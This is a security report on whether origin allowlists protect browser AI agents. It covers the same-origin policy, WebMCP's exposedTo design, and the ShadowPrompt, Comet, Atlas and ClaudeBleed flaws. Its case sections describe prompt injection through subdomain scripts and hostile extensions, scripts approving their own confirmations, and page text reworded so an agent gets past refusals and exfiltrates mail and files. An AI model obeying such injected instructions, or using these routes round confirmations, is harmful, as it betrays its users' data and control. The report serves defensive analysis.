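# Whether origin-based allowlists can secure tool access for browser agents

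## What an origin is, and what an allowlist of origins can check

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts in a browser for a user. To buy a train ticket, for example, it can open the operator's site, fill in the form and press the buttons. Browser agents include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Gemini in Chrome. An agent often works in a browser that is already logged in to the user's mail, bank and workplace, so it matters who can give it instructions and what it can access.

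One common way to set those limits is an origin allowlist, which is a list of web origins, or patterns that match origins, that a system treats as trusted. The technique is older than AI agents. Browsers have long used origins to keep websites apart, and several browser features check a list of origins before letting one site interact with another.

### The three parts of an origin

An origin consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (usually https or http), the host name (such as shop.example) and the port, a number that identifies a service on the host. Under *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), an Internet Engineering Task Force specification, two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts are identical. The path, which points to a particular page, does not affect the origin. If an address leaves out the port, the browser uses the scheme's default, 443 for https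 and 80 for http.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with four comparisons. The table repeats them for a shopping cart page whose origin is (https, shop.example, 443).

| Page to compare with the cart | Scheme | Host | Port | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order history in the same shop | https | shop.example | 443 | Yes |
| The cart, loaded without encryption | http | shop.example | 80 | No |
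| Help pages on a subdomain | https | help.shop.example | 443 | No |
| A second service on the same host | https | shop.example | 8443 | No |

The scheme must match because someone who controls the network between the user and the shop can alter a page sent over http. If the http and https versions of the shop shared an origin, the altered page could read and change the encrypted one. To explain why the host name must match too, Barth gives the example of a university where students publish pages on the main host and the grade-management software runs on a subdomain. A rule that compared only the university's domain would put a student's page and the grades in one protection domain.

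The university example also shows that an origin can be too coarse a unit. All the students publish on one host, so the browser treats their pages as a single party, even though the students may not trust each other. Barth calls this granularity partly a historical accident. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the HTML standard that browser makers maintain together, has browsers assume that anything sharing an origin is mutually trusting and has equal authority. Browsers also cannot easily enforce finer distinctions within an origin. Barth warns against giving a privilege to only some of an origin's pages, because browsers do not isolate pages of the same origin from each other, so the rest can usually get the privilege anyway.

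An allowlist may name an exact origin or hold a pattern. The pattern https://\*.example.com covers every subdomain of example.com that uses https. In the syntax described by *Permissions Policy*, a page of Mozilla's MDN documentation for web developers, this pattern does not cover example.com itself, so a developer who wants both has to list both. The syntax for Chrome extensions, described in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, also lets a star stand for either http or https, and has one special entry that matches every address with a permitted scheme.

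Wildcard patterns save work, since a company can add a subdomain without editing the list. But a developer who uses one also trusts subdomains that don't exist yet and subdomains that other people run. If example.com hands promo.example.com to an outside agency, the agency's pages match. WHATWG defines a similarly loose unit, the "site", which groups subdomains under one registered domain and ignores ports. It advises developers to compare origins instead where they can.

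### The same-origin policy and its exceptions

A script is a program that arrives with a web page and runs in the visitor's browser. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script on one origin from reading pages of another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes a user with a bank open in one tab and an attacker's site in another. The policy stops the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's page, and from reading its cookies, the small pieces of stored data a site uses to recognise a logged-in user. The two pages stay separate even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a window called a frame.

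The policy mostly restricts what a page can read from other origins. Barth notes that a page may generally send information to another origin, within some limits on format, because a browser that blocked such requests would break ordinary links. A page that already holds a secret can therefore send it to another origin, and preventing that requires a separate control.

Many pages also run scripts from other origins. When a shop's page loads an analytics company's script, the browser runs it under the shop's origin, with all the privileges of the shop's page. An origin therefore identifies the page in which code runs, not who wrote the code.

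Sites often have good reason to let others in, and browsers offer several controlled ways to do it. Cross-origin resource sharing lets a server name the origins whose scripts may read its replies. Suppose a script on shop.example wants delivery times from a courier's server. MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* sets out the exchange:

1. The browser sends the request with a header that names shop.example as the origin behind it.
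2. The courier's server replies and adds a header of its own, which names one permitted origin or contains a star, meaning any origin.
3. The browser compares the two. If they do not match, it withholds the reply from the script.

Before sending a request that could change data on the server, the browser checks whether the server will accept it. Simple requests, the kind an ordinary web form could make, skip this check, so they reach the server whether or not the script may read the answer. When a request carries credentials such as cookies, the star is invalid and the server has to name an explicit origin.

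The browser supplies the origin in step 1, and the page's script cannot choose it. In Barth's account, the header names only the origin that "caused" the browser to issue the request. A user's click and a script running on its own can produce the same header.

Pages in different windows or frames can also send each other messages. The sender can specify the origin it means to reach, and the browser discards the message if the target window holds a page from any other origin. The browser also gives the recipient the sender's origin, but the recipient's code has to check it. WHATWG's *Cross-document messaging*, another chapter of the HTML standard, tells developers to accept messages only from origins they expect, and then to check the content as well, because an attacker may have taken over an expected sender. Without the origin check, the recipient may act on messages from any page that can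 get a reference to its window.

The third mechanism, Permissions Policy, controls browser features such as the camera or the user's location. A page declares which origins may use each feature, and the declaration also binds the frames inside the page. *Permissions Policy*, the specification from the web standards consortium W3C, gives the example of a company that allows location requests only from its own pages and one partner. An attacker who embeds a frame in the company's site still cannot request the visitor's location. MDN reports that Permissions Policy does not work in some of the most widely used browsers.

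### Other code inside a trusted page

All of these mechanisms rely on the origin label, which an attacker can acquire without owning the site. Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run as if it belonged to the vulnerable site. It typically arises when a site displays text a visitor typed, such as a product review, without making sure that browsers treat it as plain text. The injected script then has the authority of the whole origin. On a clinic's site, to take Barth's example, that could include access to the user's medical records. The script's requests to any other system carry the clinic's origin, just as requests from the clinic's own code would.

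A browser extension is an add-on with its own permissions, which may include running scripts inside web pages. Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts* explains that these scripts can read the details of the pages a user visits and change them. Chrome keeps the extension's variables separate from the page's, in what it calls an isolated world. But the extension's scripts and the site's code work on the same live page, so the extension can alter a button that the site's code depends on.

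An extension's developer also uses patterns like those above to list the sites the extension may work on, and can use the same syntax to list the web pages that may send it messages. The two lists grant different permissions. A password manager may need to work on every site the user logs in to, but have no reason to accept messages from any site except its maker's.

### Why an agent is not just another script

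In a typical product, the agent sits in a panel beside the page. The user types a request, and a language model plans the steps and carries them out by clicking and typing, or by calling tools. A tool is a named function with defined inputs, such as "send message", which might take a recipient and a text. With tools, the agent doesn't have to search for the right button, and developers have a specific place to check who is calling.

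The characteristic weakness of these systems is prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly follows text in a page or other data as an instruction. For example, an agent summarising product reviews might read one that tells AI assistants to open another page, and then do so. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls prompt injection the primary new threat to agentic browsers and expects it in malicious sites, third-party frames and user reviews. A review containing an injection can appear on a reputable site that any sensible allowlist would include.

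Developers can train models to resist such text and can mark which parts of the input are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none built in. It proposes treating the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider's benefit.

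Prompt injection resembles cross-site scripting, and Wang and colleagues describe injected text as acting like a script for the agent. A site prevents cross-site scripting by displaying visitors' input as text and never running it as code. This does not stop prompt injection, because an agent can follow instructions in plain text. The site in the review example may therefore have no flaw.

The same-origin policy also does little to constrain an agent, because an agent keeps a history of what it has read as it moves from page to page. A script runs in one page, and the browser checks its origin whenever it tries to access another page's data. If an agent reads an address in the user's mail and later types it into a form on a forum, no script has requested data from another origin, so the browser has nothing to check. People do the same when they copy from one tab and paste into another. Wang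 and colleagues regard that as authorised, since the user knows about the transfer and chose to make it. When an agent moves the text, the user may not have chosen to transfer it.

Much of this access is intentional. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that a user who wants a page summarised may expect the summary to cover its embedded frames, and that some requests need information from several sites at once. The agent also acts within the user's own sessions, so websites treat its clicks as the logged-in user's. They conclude that when an agent can read across origins and act on pages, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The policy stops an attacker's script from reading the bank's page, but text written by the attacker may get the agent to read it.

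### Three jobs for a list of origins

Developers who want something firmer than the model's own judgement turn to allowlists. The phrase covers lists that do three different jobs.

A caller list names the origins that may send instructions to an agent or call a tool. An office calendar, for instance, might offer a "create event" tool and accept calls only from the company's own chat site.

An origin allowlist names the origins that an agent may read or act on. An agent doing a user's weekly shopping might have access to the supermarket's site and a recipe site, but not the bank's.

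A destination list names the origins that may receive data or supply resources, such as images, to a page or program. A firm could let its agent read receipts wherever they arrive but send the details only to the firm's expenses system.

An origin may belong on one of these lists but not on another. For example, an agent that sorts a user's mail needs access to the webmail site, but it shouldn't follow instructions in every message, because strangers write much of the site's content. An allowlist can control whether the agent may open the mailbox, but it can't identify which text inside came from the user.

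In the cases that follow, some lists controlled who could call a tool, while others controlled where an agent could act or where its data could go. An overly broad pattern or an outdated list does different damage in each role. Even an exact and current list leaves open which program made a call and what the user wanted. Suppose the calendar tool receives a call that correctly carries the chat site's origin. The call may have come from the chat site's own code, a library the site loads from another company, an extension working in the page, or a script that arrived through a cross-site scripting flaw. The user may have asked for the event or may never have heard of it.

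## WebMCP: how a website chooses which origins see its tools

WebMCP is a draft browser interface that lets a web page offer its functions to AI agents as tools. A shop, for example, might offer a tool that looks up a customer's orders. The name refers to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI applications already use to call tools on servers. WebMCP's tools have much the same form but run inside the page. For each tool, a developer can supply a list named exposedTo of the web origins that may find and run it.

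Editors from Microsoft and Google maintain *WebMCP*, a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group. It is not a W3C Standard or on W3C's track to become one, though by June 2026 the group was moving the work to a W3C Working Group, the kind of group that writes standards. According to the minutes of the 20 August *WebML CG Teleconference* (W3C, 2026), W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviewers had not yet formally responded, and a threat model was still in draft.

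Chrome and Microsoft Edge already offer WebMCP in origin trials, which let a website use an unfinished feature with its ordinary visitors for a limited time. Chrome's trial covers versions 149 to 156, according to *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026). Edge's began with version 150. In a table checked on 5 November 2026, the unofficial community guide *WebMCP* also lists OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app as supporting WebMCP and Brave as experimenting with it in its assistant, Leo. Mozilla and Apple were still discussing their positions for Firefox and Safari.

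### From registration to reply

Chrome's guide for developers, *Imperative API* by Klepper and Beaufort (2026), includes an order-lookup tool. An agent would use it like this:

1. The page's script registers the tool with the browser. It supplies a name, a plain-language description, a schema that defines the allowed inputs (here a period, such as today or the last 30 days) and the function that does the work.
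2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers and receives their names, descriptions and schemas.
3. The agent's language model matches the user's request to one of the descriptions and fills in the inputs.
4. The browser hands the inputs to the page, and the page's function runs there.
5. The function returns its result, in this case the order's number, shipping status and location, and the agent carries on with the user's request.

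A developer can also turn a web form into a tool by annotating it, and can withdraw a tool once it no longer applies.

Because the function runs in a page where the user has already logged in, the tool needs no separate login. The shop's server receives a request from the shop's own page, just as it would if the user had opened the order history by hand.

This convenience is also the main risk. Huang (2025) warns in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of Microsoft slides, that a bank's password-reset tool can become a target for attacks from other sites.

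### The controls on tools and callers

Before a page can register a tool, the browser checks the "tools" Permissions Policy. By default, the page in the tab and any frames from the same origin can register tools. A frame from another origin can't unless the page that embeds it delegates the permission. A site can switch the feature off by sending an empty policy.

By default, documents from other origins cannot find or run a tool that a page has registered. To give some of them access, the developer lists their origins in exposedTo when registering the tool. A listed origin can then use the tool whether it embeds the site or the site embeds it. Chrome for Developers describes the entries as specific, secure origins, which in practice means exact https origins. It gives no syntax for patterns like the ones extension developers can use, so a company that wants to admit two of its partner's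 subdomains has to list both.

The calling page has to opt in as well. When its script asks the browser for tools, it gets only those from its own origin unless it names other origins to include. This protects the caller, because a hostile frame could register a tool whose description contains a prompt injection, and the page's assistant would read that description while choosing a tool. Reilly Grant, a member of the W3C group, asked for an explicit opt-in like this on 14 May. According to W3C's minutes for that day, the group settled on a looser rule modelled on cross-document messaging, in which the caller learns who registered each tool and decides what to trust. Chrome's published interface nevertheless has the opt-in.

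According to the August 2026 version of the Chrome for Developers overview, WebMCP also works only in origin-isolated documents, which cannot use document.domain. This old browser feature lets pages on two subdomains of one site set aside the difference between their host names, so that their scripts can access each other's pages. If a page did this after registering a tool, it would weaken the boundary on which the caller list depends. The restriction keeps the page's origin stable for as long as the tool exists. Google removed this passage in its 7 October revision without explaining whether Chrome's behaviour had changed.

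### The debate of 16 April 2026

The group settled the main parts of this design at a meeting on 16 April. W3C's minutes only summarize the arguments. Dominic Farolino, from Google's team, presented a design modelled on cross-document messaging. He left open what should happen when a developer gives no exposedTo list, and whether an embedding page should be able to restrict the lists of the pages it embeds.

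Johann Hofmann wanted tools hidden by default from both the embedding page and the agent. His example was a bank that offers a tool for making transactions. An attacker could embed the bank's page and, without calling the tool directly, surround the frame with text that persuaded the user's agent to call it. Hofmann thought this came close to violating the same-origin policy and would discourage sites from adopting WebMCP.

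Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla expected sample code on the web to contain unsafe defaults. Khushal Sagar described a developer who copies code from the web into a frame, after which every agent would mix the frame's tools with those of the surrounding page.

Farolino hoped that sites with tools would be more careful about who embeds them, but wondered whether that was too much to ask. Farolino also regarded the agent as an extension of the user. On that view, tools add no new attack, because an attacker who can trick the user into pressing a bank's buttons can already get the same result.

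That argument is partly right. An agent that clicks and types can press a transfer button whether or not the bank offers a transfer tool, and hiding the tool would not stop the agent from following injected text. But Google recommends WebMCP to developers because a single call replaces a chain of steps, each of which the agent might misread. That reliability also helps an attacker. Many developers will copy sample code and never look at the setting, which strengthens the case for a safe default.

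The group also discussed wildcards. Farolino's prototype passed the caller's origin to the tool's code so that the code could check it. Hofmann saw a wildcard as an exception to that protection and thought a new interface should treat wildcards differently than older interfaces do. Hofmann also worried about a "rug pull", in which a framed tool behaves helpfully at first and later feeds harmful text to the embedding page's assistant. Yoav Weiss took a middle position, with tools open to agents and same-origin pages but closed to other origins. He saw no immediate need for embedding pages to restrict their frames' lists, but wanted the group to be able to add this later.

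The group resolved to combine Permissions Policy with exposedTo, where a page lists, at registration, the origins that can see a tool. Chrome's defaults match Weiss's position. Hofmann's position prevailed on the default for other origins, and the "tools" policy lets an embedding page refuse tools from its frames. But the agent can still use any tool a page registers. The policy is little help in the bank example because the attacker controls the embedding page and would grant the permission.

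### A bank and its partner

Suppose bank.example offers two tools, "show balance" and "send payment". A budgeting site, budget.example, has its own chat assistant and shows the bank's page in a frame. The bank lists budget.example in exposedTo for "show balance" and sets no exposedTo list for "send payment". The budgeting site allows the frame to register tools, and its assistant requests the bank's tools from the browser by origin.

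| Who wants to use the tools | Show balance | Send payment |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own pages | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant on budget.example | Yes | No |
| A page on any unlisted origin | No | No |
| The agent in the user's browser | Yes | Yes |

Chrome for Developers warns that even a read-only tool can reveal information about a user, and advises developers to expose such a tool only to sites with which they would share the data directly. By listing budget.example, the bank has in effect agreed to give the budgeting company the user's balance. Scripts from advertisers and analytics firms on the company's pages share its origin, so they can call the tool too. Chrome for Developers advises exposing tools that change something only to origins the developer trusts to act on the user's behalf, which is why the bank in this example does not expose payments to budget.example.

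If a hostile site embeds the bank's page and grants the frame permission to register tools, exposedTo stops the site's own script from finding or running them, but the user's agent can still do both. If the user is still logged in to the bank inside the frame, text on the hostile page might persuade the agent to send a payment. The bank's exposedTo list doesn't block that call because it comes from the agent, not the hostile page.

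Like any site, the bank can close this route by telling browsers not to display its pages in other sites' frames. Farolino similarly argued in April that an embedded page should check who is embedding it. But neither measure covers the case where an agent reads a hostile page in one tab and then calls the bank's tool in another.

### Agents that are not web pages

The group's chair noted in May that an agent can work from inside a web page, a browser extension or the browser itself. The exposedTo list suits the assistant on budget.example because that assistant runs in a document with a web origin, whereas an agent built into the browser isn't a web document. The draft calls any agent that the browser provides or hosts a "browser's agent", including one that arrives as an extension. In Chrome's account, registering a tool makes it available to agents, and exposedTo then adds other websites.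 The list accepts only secure origins, so developers have no documented way to use it to admit Chrome's own agent and refuse an extension's, or the reverse.

The group has considered letting the list include native agents as well as origins. Its *security privacy questionnaire*, prepared for W3C's reviewers, describes exposedTo as controlling which origins "or native-agents" can discover a tool, with the name for native agents still undecided. Such a setting could let sites hide a tool from agents as well as from other sites, as Hofmann wanted in April. The wording suggests a single label for all native agents, which would not let a site choose among them. Klepper and Beaufort's guide, updated on 21 September, does not mention this option.

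A site can also limit native agents by not registering a tool, or by waiting to register it until the user reaches a page where the tool makes sense. That choice affects every agent, though, and an agent without the tool may still be able to click through the page.

The tool's code can also stop and ask the user. In June the group began redesigning this feature, partly for agents that run outside the user's browser. According to W3C's minutes for 11 June, the group agreed to start with an "interactive" mode, in which the page collects the answer. It kept discussing two other modes, one in which the agent displays a form and one that sends the user to a separate address. Brandon Walderman explained that the separate address suits passwords and other sensitive details, because with a form the agent's software could read what the user typed even if the language model never received it.

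If the page displays the request, an agent that can press buttons might answer it instead of the user. VanderSloot had asked in May for a guarantee that the user would always see such requests. He also pointed out that an abusive site could pester people with them.

An extension's access to a page's tools depends first on the browser's permission system and the user's decision to install the extension. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration site, describes an extension that collects a page's tools and passes them to the user's agent with the page's address and the scope of its permissions. The W3C group has an open proposal for a dedicated interface through which extensions could list and call tools. A participant from the WebExtensions Community Group had asked whether extensions should also be able to offer tools to the browser or to websites. The April meeting did not settle either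 matter, and the chair planned joint talks. Google has told developers that it may revise its Chrome Web Store policies as agents in extensions develop.

The remaining limits depend on the agent's developer, and a bank can't require them of an agent that calls its tools. In guidance that covers agents in extensions and cross-origin frames, Google advises developers to confirm actions with the user and to restrict the agent to origins relevant to the task. It also suggests having a separate model compare each planned call with the user's request.

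### Hints about what a tool does

Developers can attach three safety hints to a tool. The read-only hint marks a tool that changes nothing, such as a product search. The consequential hint marks a significant or irreversible action, such as booking a flight or transferring money, so that the browser or agent can insist on the user's confirmation. The untrusted-content hint marks a tool whose results may contain text from strangers, such as customer reviews, so that the agent can handle them with more care. All three are off by default.

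The hints enforce nothing by themselves. If an agent ignores the hint that marks a payment tool as consequential, the payment goes through like any other call. Google asks agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise. It also asks them to mark off untrusted results as data, but this still relies on the model to comply.

At the May meeting, Hofmann argued that a read-only hint alone was too coarse, because people like to explore and undo. Drafting an email is reversible, unlike sending it, and a calendar invitation to other people is harder to classify. Farolino suggested putting such details in the tool's description to give the agent more context. Hofmann objected that the hints are meant for the software around the model, which can use them to apply fixed rules, such as withholding certain tools when the model is less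 trusted. Huang gave the example of an agent that does research using only tools marked read-only. The group resolved only to identify use cases, and Chrome's documentation has since added the consequential hint.

The hints are useful when the site is honest, but a dishonest site can label a purchase as read-only or leave off the consequential hint. An agent therefore risks little by believing a hint that calls for more caution, but it risks more by believing the read-only hint, which calls for less. agent-browser, a command-line tool for controlling a browser, labels the tools it finds on a page as untrusted and leaves out their hints unless the user asks for them. Google's example extension always trusts the hints, to show developers what effect they have.

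Honest sites can cause trouble too, if a tool's name is ambiguous. Huang's slides describe a shop with a tool called "finalizeCart", which might mean reviewing the cart or completing the purchase. If the user only wanted to look at the cart and the agent places an order, it is unclear whether the agent or the shop is to blame. A consequential hint would help, provided the shop sets it and the agent acts on it.

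The slides also describe a dress search that asks for the shopper's age, location and whether she is pregnant, as well as her size. An agent that has this information may supply it, and the shop can then build a profile of someone who never agreed to share those details. exposedTo doesn't prevent this, because the shop doesn't call any other origin's tools and the data goes to the origin that registered the search.

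## ShadowPrompt: a wildcard that trusted every subdomain of claude.ai

WebMCP's exposedTo list takes exact origins, but Chrome's older caller list for browser extensions accepts wildcard patterns. Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which puts an agent in a panel beside the page, used a wildcard to accept prompts from every subdomain of claude.ai. One of those subdomains hosted another company's code, which had a cross-site scripting flaw, so any website could have sent the agent instructions as if the user had typed them.

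Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, found the problem, which The Hacker News reported under the codename ShadowPrompt. According to Koi, the extension had more than three million users. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, dates the public coverage to 26 March 2026, after both companies with vulnerable code had fixed it.

### From a CAPTCHA to the agent

The wildcard served an onboarding demonstration that Anthropic had built for new users, in which a web page sent a prompt to the extension and Claude carried it out. The extension checked that the page's host matched \*.claude.ai, but not whether the page was related to onboarding. It also accepted any text as the prompt, not just the text the demonstration needed.

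Anthropic used a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from bots) made by Arkose Labs, whose code ran on a subdomain of claude.ai. The current version was sound, but Yomtov found an older, vulnerable version still online. It accepted messages from any website without checking the sender's origin, an omission WHATWG warns developers about, and displayed the messages' text in a way that let a script run.

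A hostile page could load the old component in an invisible frame and use the flaw to run its own script there, which could then send the extension a prompt. The browser correctly identified the sender as a subdomain of claude.ai, so the extension accepted the message.

In a demonstration, Koi obtained a lasting access token for a user's Gmail, Drive and contacts. An attacker could also have exported the user's chat history or sent emails in the user's name. The user only had to visit the hostile page, and no permission prompt appeared.

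In ordinary prompt injection, a developer can mark the planted text as data. The ShadowPrompt text arrived in the sidebar as the user's own request, so the model had no such clue that a stranger had written it. The extension relied on its caller list to distinguish the user's requests from a stranger's.

The same-origin policy kept the CAPTCHA's script from reading claude.ai's pages. In that respect, hosting a vendor's code on its own subdomain is safer than loading it into the main page. The wildcard undid this separation by giving both hosts the same right to instruct the agent.

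### Why the vendor's flaw still needed fixing

Koi's timeline has two repairs, five weeks apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | Anthropic receives the report, and confirms the flaw the next day |
| 15 January 2026 | Anthropic releases a fix that accepts messages only from https://claude.ai |
| 27 January | Anthropic closes the report |
| 29 January | Anthropic reopens it because the flaw in the CAPTCHA component remains |
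| 3 February | Arkose receives a report of its flaw, and confirms it the next day |
| 19 February | Arkose fixes the flaw |
| 24 February | A full retest finds both problems resolved, and the report closes |

Anthropic's fix, which The Hacker News identifies as version 1.0.41, protected only browsers that had installed it. Older versions still accepted prompts from every subdomain, so any website could attack their users while the vulnerable component stayed online. Anthropic reopened the report to protect those users.

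Arkose could fix its component without any action by users, because the component came from a server. The server now refuses requests for the old component. But this closed only the route Yomtov had found. Users who never updated the extension would still be vulnerable if any other subdomain of claude.ai had a similar flaw.

*Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues, 2020) describes how a script on a subdomain can also threaten a site that has no extension. Sites can share a cookie with all their subdomains, and a script on any of them may then be able to read it and take over the user's session. Browsers also treat requests between subdomains as coming from the same site, which defeats a common defence against forged requests. A site can protect its login cookies by tying them to a single host. Koi reported no attack of this kind on claude.ai, but the possibility is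 a reason to fix flaws on subdomains regardless of what the extension accepts.

### Why developers write wildcards

By default, no web page can send messages to a Chrome extension. A developer who wants an onboarding page to start a task has to list the pages that can send messages. The sample list from Chrome for Developers consists of two subdomain wildcards, one of which also allows pages loaded without encryption. A developer who adapts the sample by changing the names will end up with a wildcard. In April, VanderSloot had a similar worry about WebMCP, that developers would copy unsafe sample code.

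Chrome rejects patterns that would admit the whole web or every host under an ending such as .com. But it allows a pattern that covers all of one company's hosts, and the company may not run all of them itself.

Vendors often have reasons to run their software on a customer's subdomain. Fingerprint, which sells software for recognising returning visitors, tells customers that serving its script from their own subdomain stops ad blockers from blocking it and makes browsers treat its cookies as the site's own. Arkose Labs' *Domain Policy* lists standard hosts under arkoselabs.com and mentions that some customers get custom endpoints. If Anthropic's CAPTCHA had run on one of the standard hosts, the wildcard would not have matched it.

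Some subdomains belong to people with even weaker ties to the organisation. Squarcina and colleagues found that some institutions give a subdomain of their own domain to each visitor on eduroam, a wireless network that universities share. A wildcard for such a domain could cover a visiting student's laptop. Another risk is that subdomains can change hands.

The main advantage of a wildcard is that it means less upkeep for a company with many hosts. With exact matching, someone has to add each new host to the list before it goes live, or it won't work. When the list is part of an extension, every addition also means releasing a new version and waiting for users to install it.

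Login services have also had to choose between exact addresses and patterns. When a user signs in to one site with an account from another, the login service sends the browser back to the first site with a code that the site can exchange for access. To keep the code from going elsewhere, the service checks the return address against those the site has registered, which serve as a kind of destination list. Some services let a site register a single pattern to cover many addresses. According to the IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, patterns proved "more error-prone to manage" than exact addresses, and attackers exploited several of the errors.

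Some matching software could misinterpret a wildcard and accept an address on an unrelated domain. But the IETF also warns about wildcards that work as intended, because anyone who gains control of a host under the domain can receive the codes. It now requires exact matching, except that the port number may vary for apps that receive the code on the user's own device.

Exact matching seems to have caused little difficulty for Claude's onboarding. Anthropic's fix left a single origin on the list, which suggests that the demonstration needed only the main site. Exact matching would be harder for a company with dozens of hosts that need to reach an agent, though the company could make it easier by routing their requests through one carefully guarded page.

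### The same pattern in two AI browsers

Perplexity made this mistake before Anthropic did. In August 2025 the security firm Hacktron found that the agent extension in Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, accepted messages from any subdomain of perplexity.ai, and that one subdomain had a cross-site scripting flaw. Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) describes using the flaw to read a user's mail and give the agent tasks. UXSS stands for universal cross-site scripting, which reaches pages on every site. Hacktron reported the problem on 19 August, and Perplexity released a patch within a day.

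OpenAI's Atlas browser gave privileged functions to pages on any subdomain of openai.com. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026) describes how a cross-site scripting flaw on OpenAI's forum let an attacker access browsing history and open or close tabs. OpenAI rated the flaw medium severity and fixed it by restricting the functions to subdomains of chatgpt.com. This excluded the forum but kept a wildcard, so a similar flaw on any chatgpt.com subdomain could reach the same functions.

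The Atlas flaw took longer to find than the one in Comet. In *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, Pedhapati and sudi describe searching the permitted hosts for days before finding a vulnerable one. They conclude that "both had overly permissive allowlists" and expect other AI browsers to have similar problems. The long search suggests that most of OpenAI's hosts were reasonably secure, but the attackers needed only one vulnerable host.

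### How the risk grows with the number of hosts

Suppose, for illustration, that each of forty hosts has a 2% chance, in any year, of having a flaw that lets an attacker run a script there, and that the hosts are independent. The chance that all forty stay free of such flaws for a year is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one has a flaw is about 55%.

| Hosts that match the pattern | Chance that at least one has a flaw in a year |
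|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 87% |

Securing each host can reduce the total risk less than shortening the list. If the company halved the risk on all forty hosts, to 1% each, the total would still be about 33%. If it removed thirty-nine of them from the list, the total would fall to 2% even if it fixed nothing.

The example can't give the actual risk for claude.ai because real hosts are neither equally risky nor independent. An old, unmaintained component is probably riskier than a login page that engineers check every week. Hosts that run the same software tend to share flaws, which makes it less likely that at least one is vulnerable, but a single mistake may then expose several at once.

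Forty subdomains is a modest number for a large site. Squarcina and colleagues found about 26 million subdomains for 50,000 popular domains, an average of roughly 520 each. That average probably overstates the typical case, because some organisations, such as universities, have very many subdomains, and some of the names don't lead to a web page. Still, a developer who writes a wildcard is unlikely to know how many hosts it covers.

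Koi concluded that an agent's security is "only as strong as the weakest origin in its trust boundary". A list of many origins is even less secure than its weakest one, because an attacker can use any host that fails. If forty hosts each have an independent 2% risk of compromise, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 45%.

### What the exact match still assumes

The exact match fixed the wildcard flaw that ShadowPrompt exploited. Scripts on other claude.ai subdomains can no longer send prompts to the extension, whether the scripts come from a vendor, a forgotten test page or an attacker. Anthropic also no longer has to check how each new subdomain could affect the agent.

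The new check trusts only claude.ai instead of every subdomain, but claude.ai is a large application, so its risk may be well above the 2% in the example. If the site had a cross-site scripting flaw, messages from an injected script would pass the check. The check also assumes that a message from claude.ai reflects what the user wants. In May 2026 Anthropic limited what such messages could do by replacing free-text prompts from the page with nine fixed tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), however, another extension able to run a script on claude.ai could still trigger those tasks as of 14 July.

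## Extensions that act from inside a trusted page

After Anthropic removed the wildcard behind ShadowPrompt, its Chrome extension accepted prompts from only one web origin, https://claude.ai. But other extensions can run code there too. For example, a translation extension that works on every site also runs its scripts on claude.ai. Chrome also lets an extension run a script as part of the page, and a message from such a script carries the page's origin.

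Between May and November 2026, researchers published four findings that depend on this gap between an origin and the code running in it. In each, a third-party extension could command an AI assistant through a genuine page belonging to the assistant's maker.

All four require a hostile extension in the user's browser. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers this realistic. Attackers have put more malicious extensions into web stores in recent years. The stores often remove them quickly, but many people may install one first. Attackers have also bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent a malicious update to all their existing users.

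### ClaudeBleed: any script on the page

LayerX, a cybersecurity firm, reported the ClaudeBleed flaw to Anthropic on 27 April. The Claude extension checked that a message came from claude.ai and then gave its text to the agent as a prompt. It could not identify which program on the page had sent the message. LayerX's test extension requested no special permissions, but it could give the agent any instruction by running a script on claude.ai.

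The test extension used the agent to share a file from the user's Google Drive with an outsider, send an email in the user's name and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. It also had the agent summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

Claude normally asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. In version 1.0.69, which LayerX tested, a script could approve its own request, because the extension accepted approvals through the same channel as prompts and did not tie them to particular actions. Claude still blocked some actions, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders. The researchers got past such refusals by changing the wording on the page so that the agent mistook a sharing button for something harmless.

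Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the issue and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code but required approval before the agent opened a site or interacted with a page. The extension asked for this approval in its side panel, which scripts on the page could not reach.

LayerX found two ways around the approvals. A hostile extension could detect when the user had chosen "Act without asking", a mode that turns them off. It could also open a separate agent session that skipped the approvals, even if the user had kept the default mode, "Ask before acting". In both cases the Claude extension still accepted any instruction from any script on claude.ai.

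### Nine fixed tasks and a simulated click

In May, nine fixed tasks replaced free-text prompts. Three are practice exercises for new users, three work on the DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow sites, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. The Hacker News calls the change a real improvement because a page can no longer "put words in Claude's mouth".

The user starts one of these tasks by clicking a button on claude.ai. A script in the Claude extension detects the click and sends the extension the task to open. Browsers mark whether a click came from the user or from a script, but Anthropic's script did not check the mark. According to TechRadar, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security found that any browser extension could start the tasks by simulating the click.

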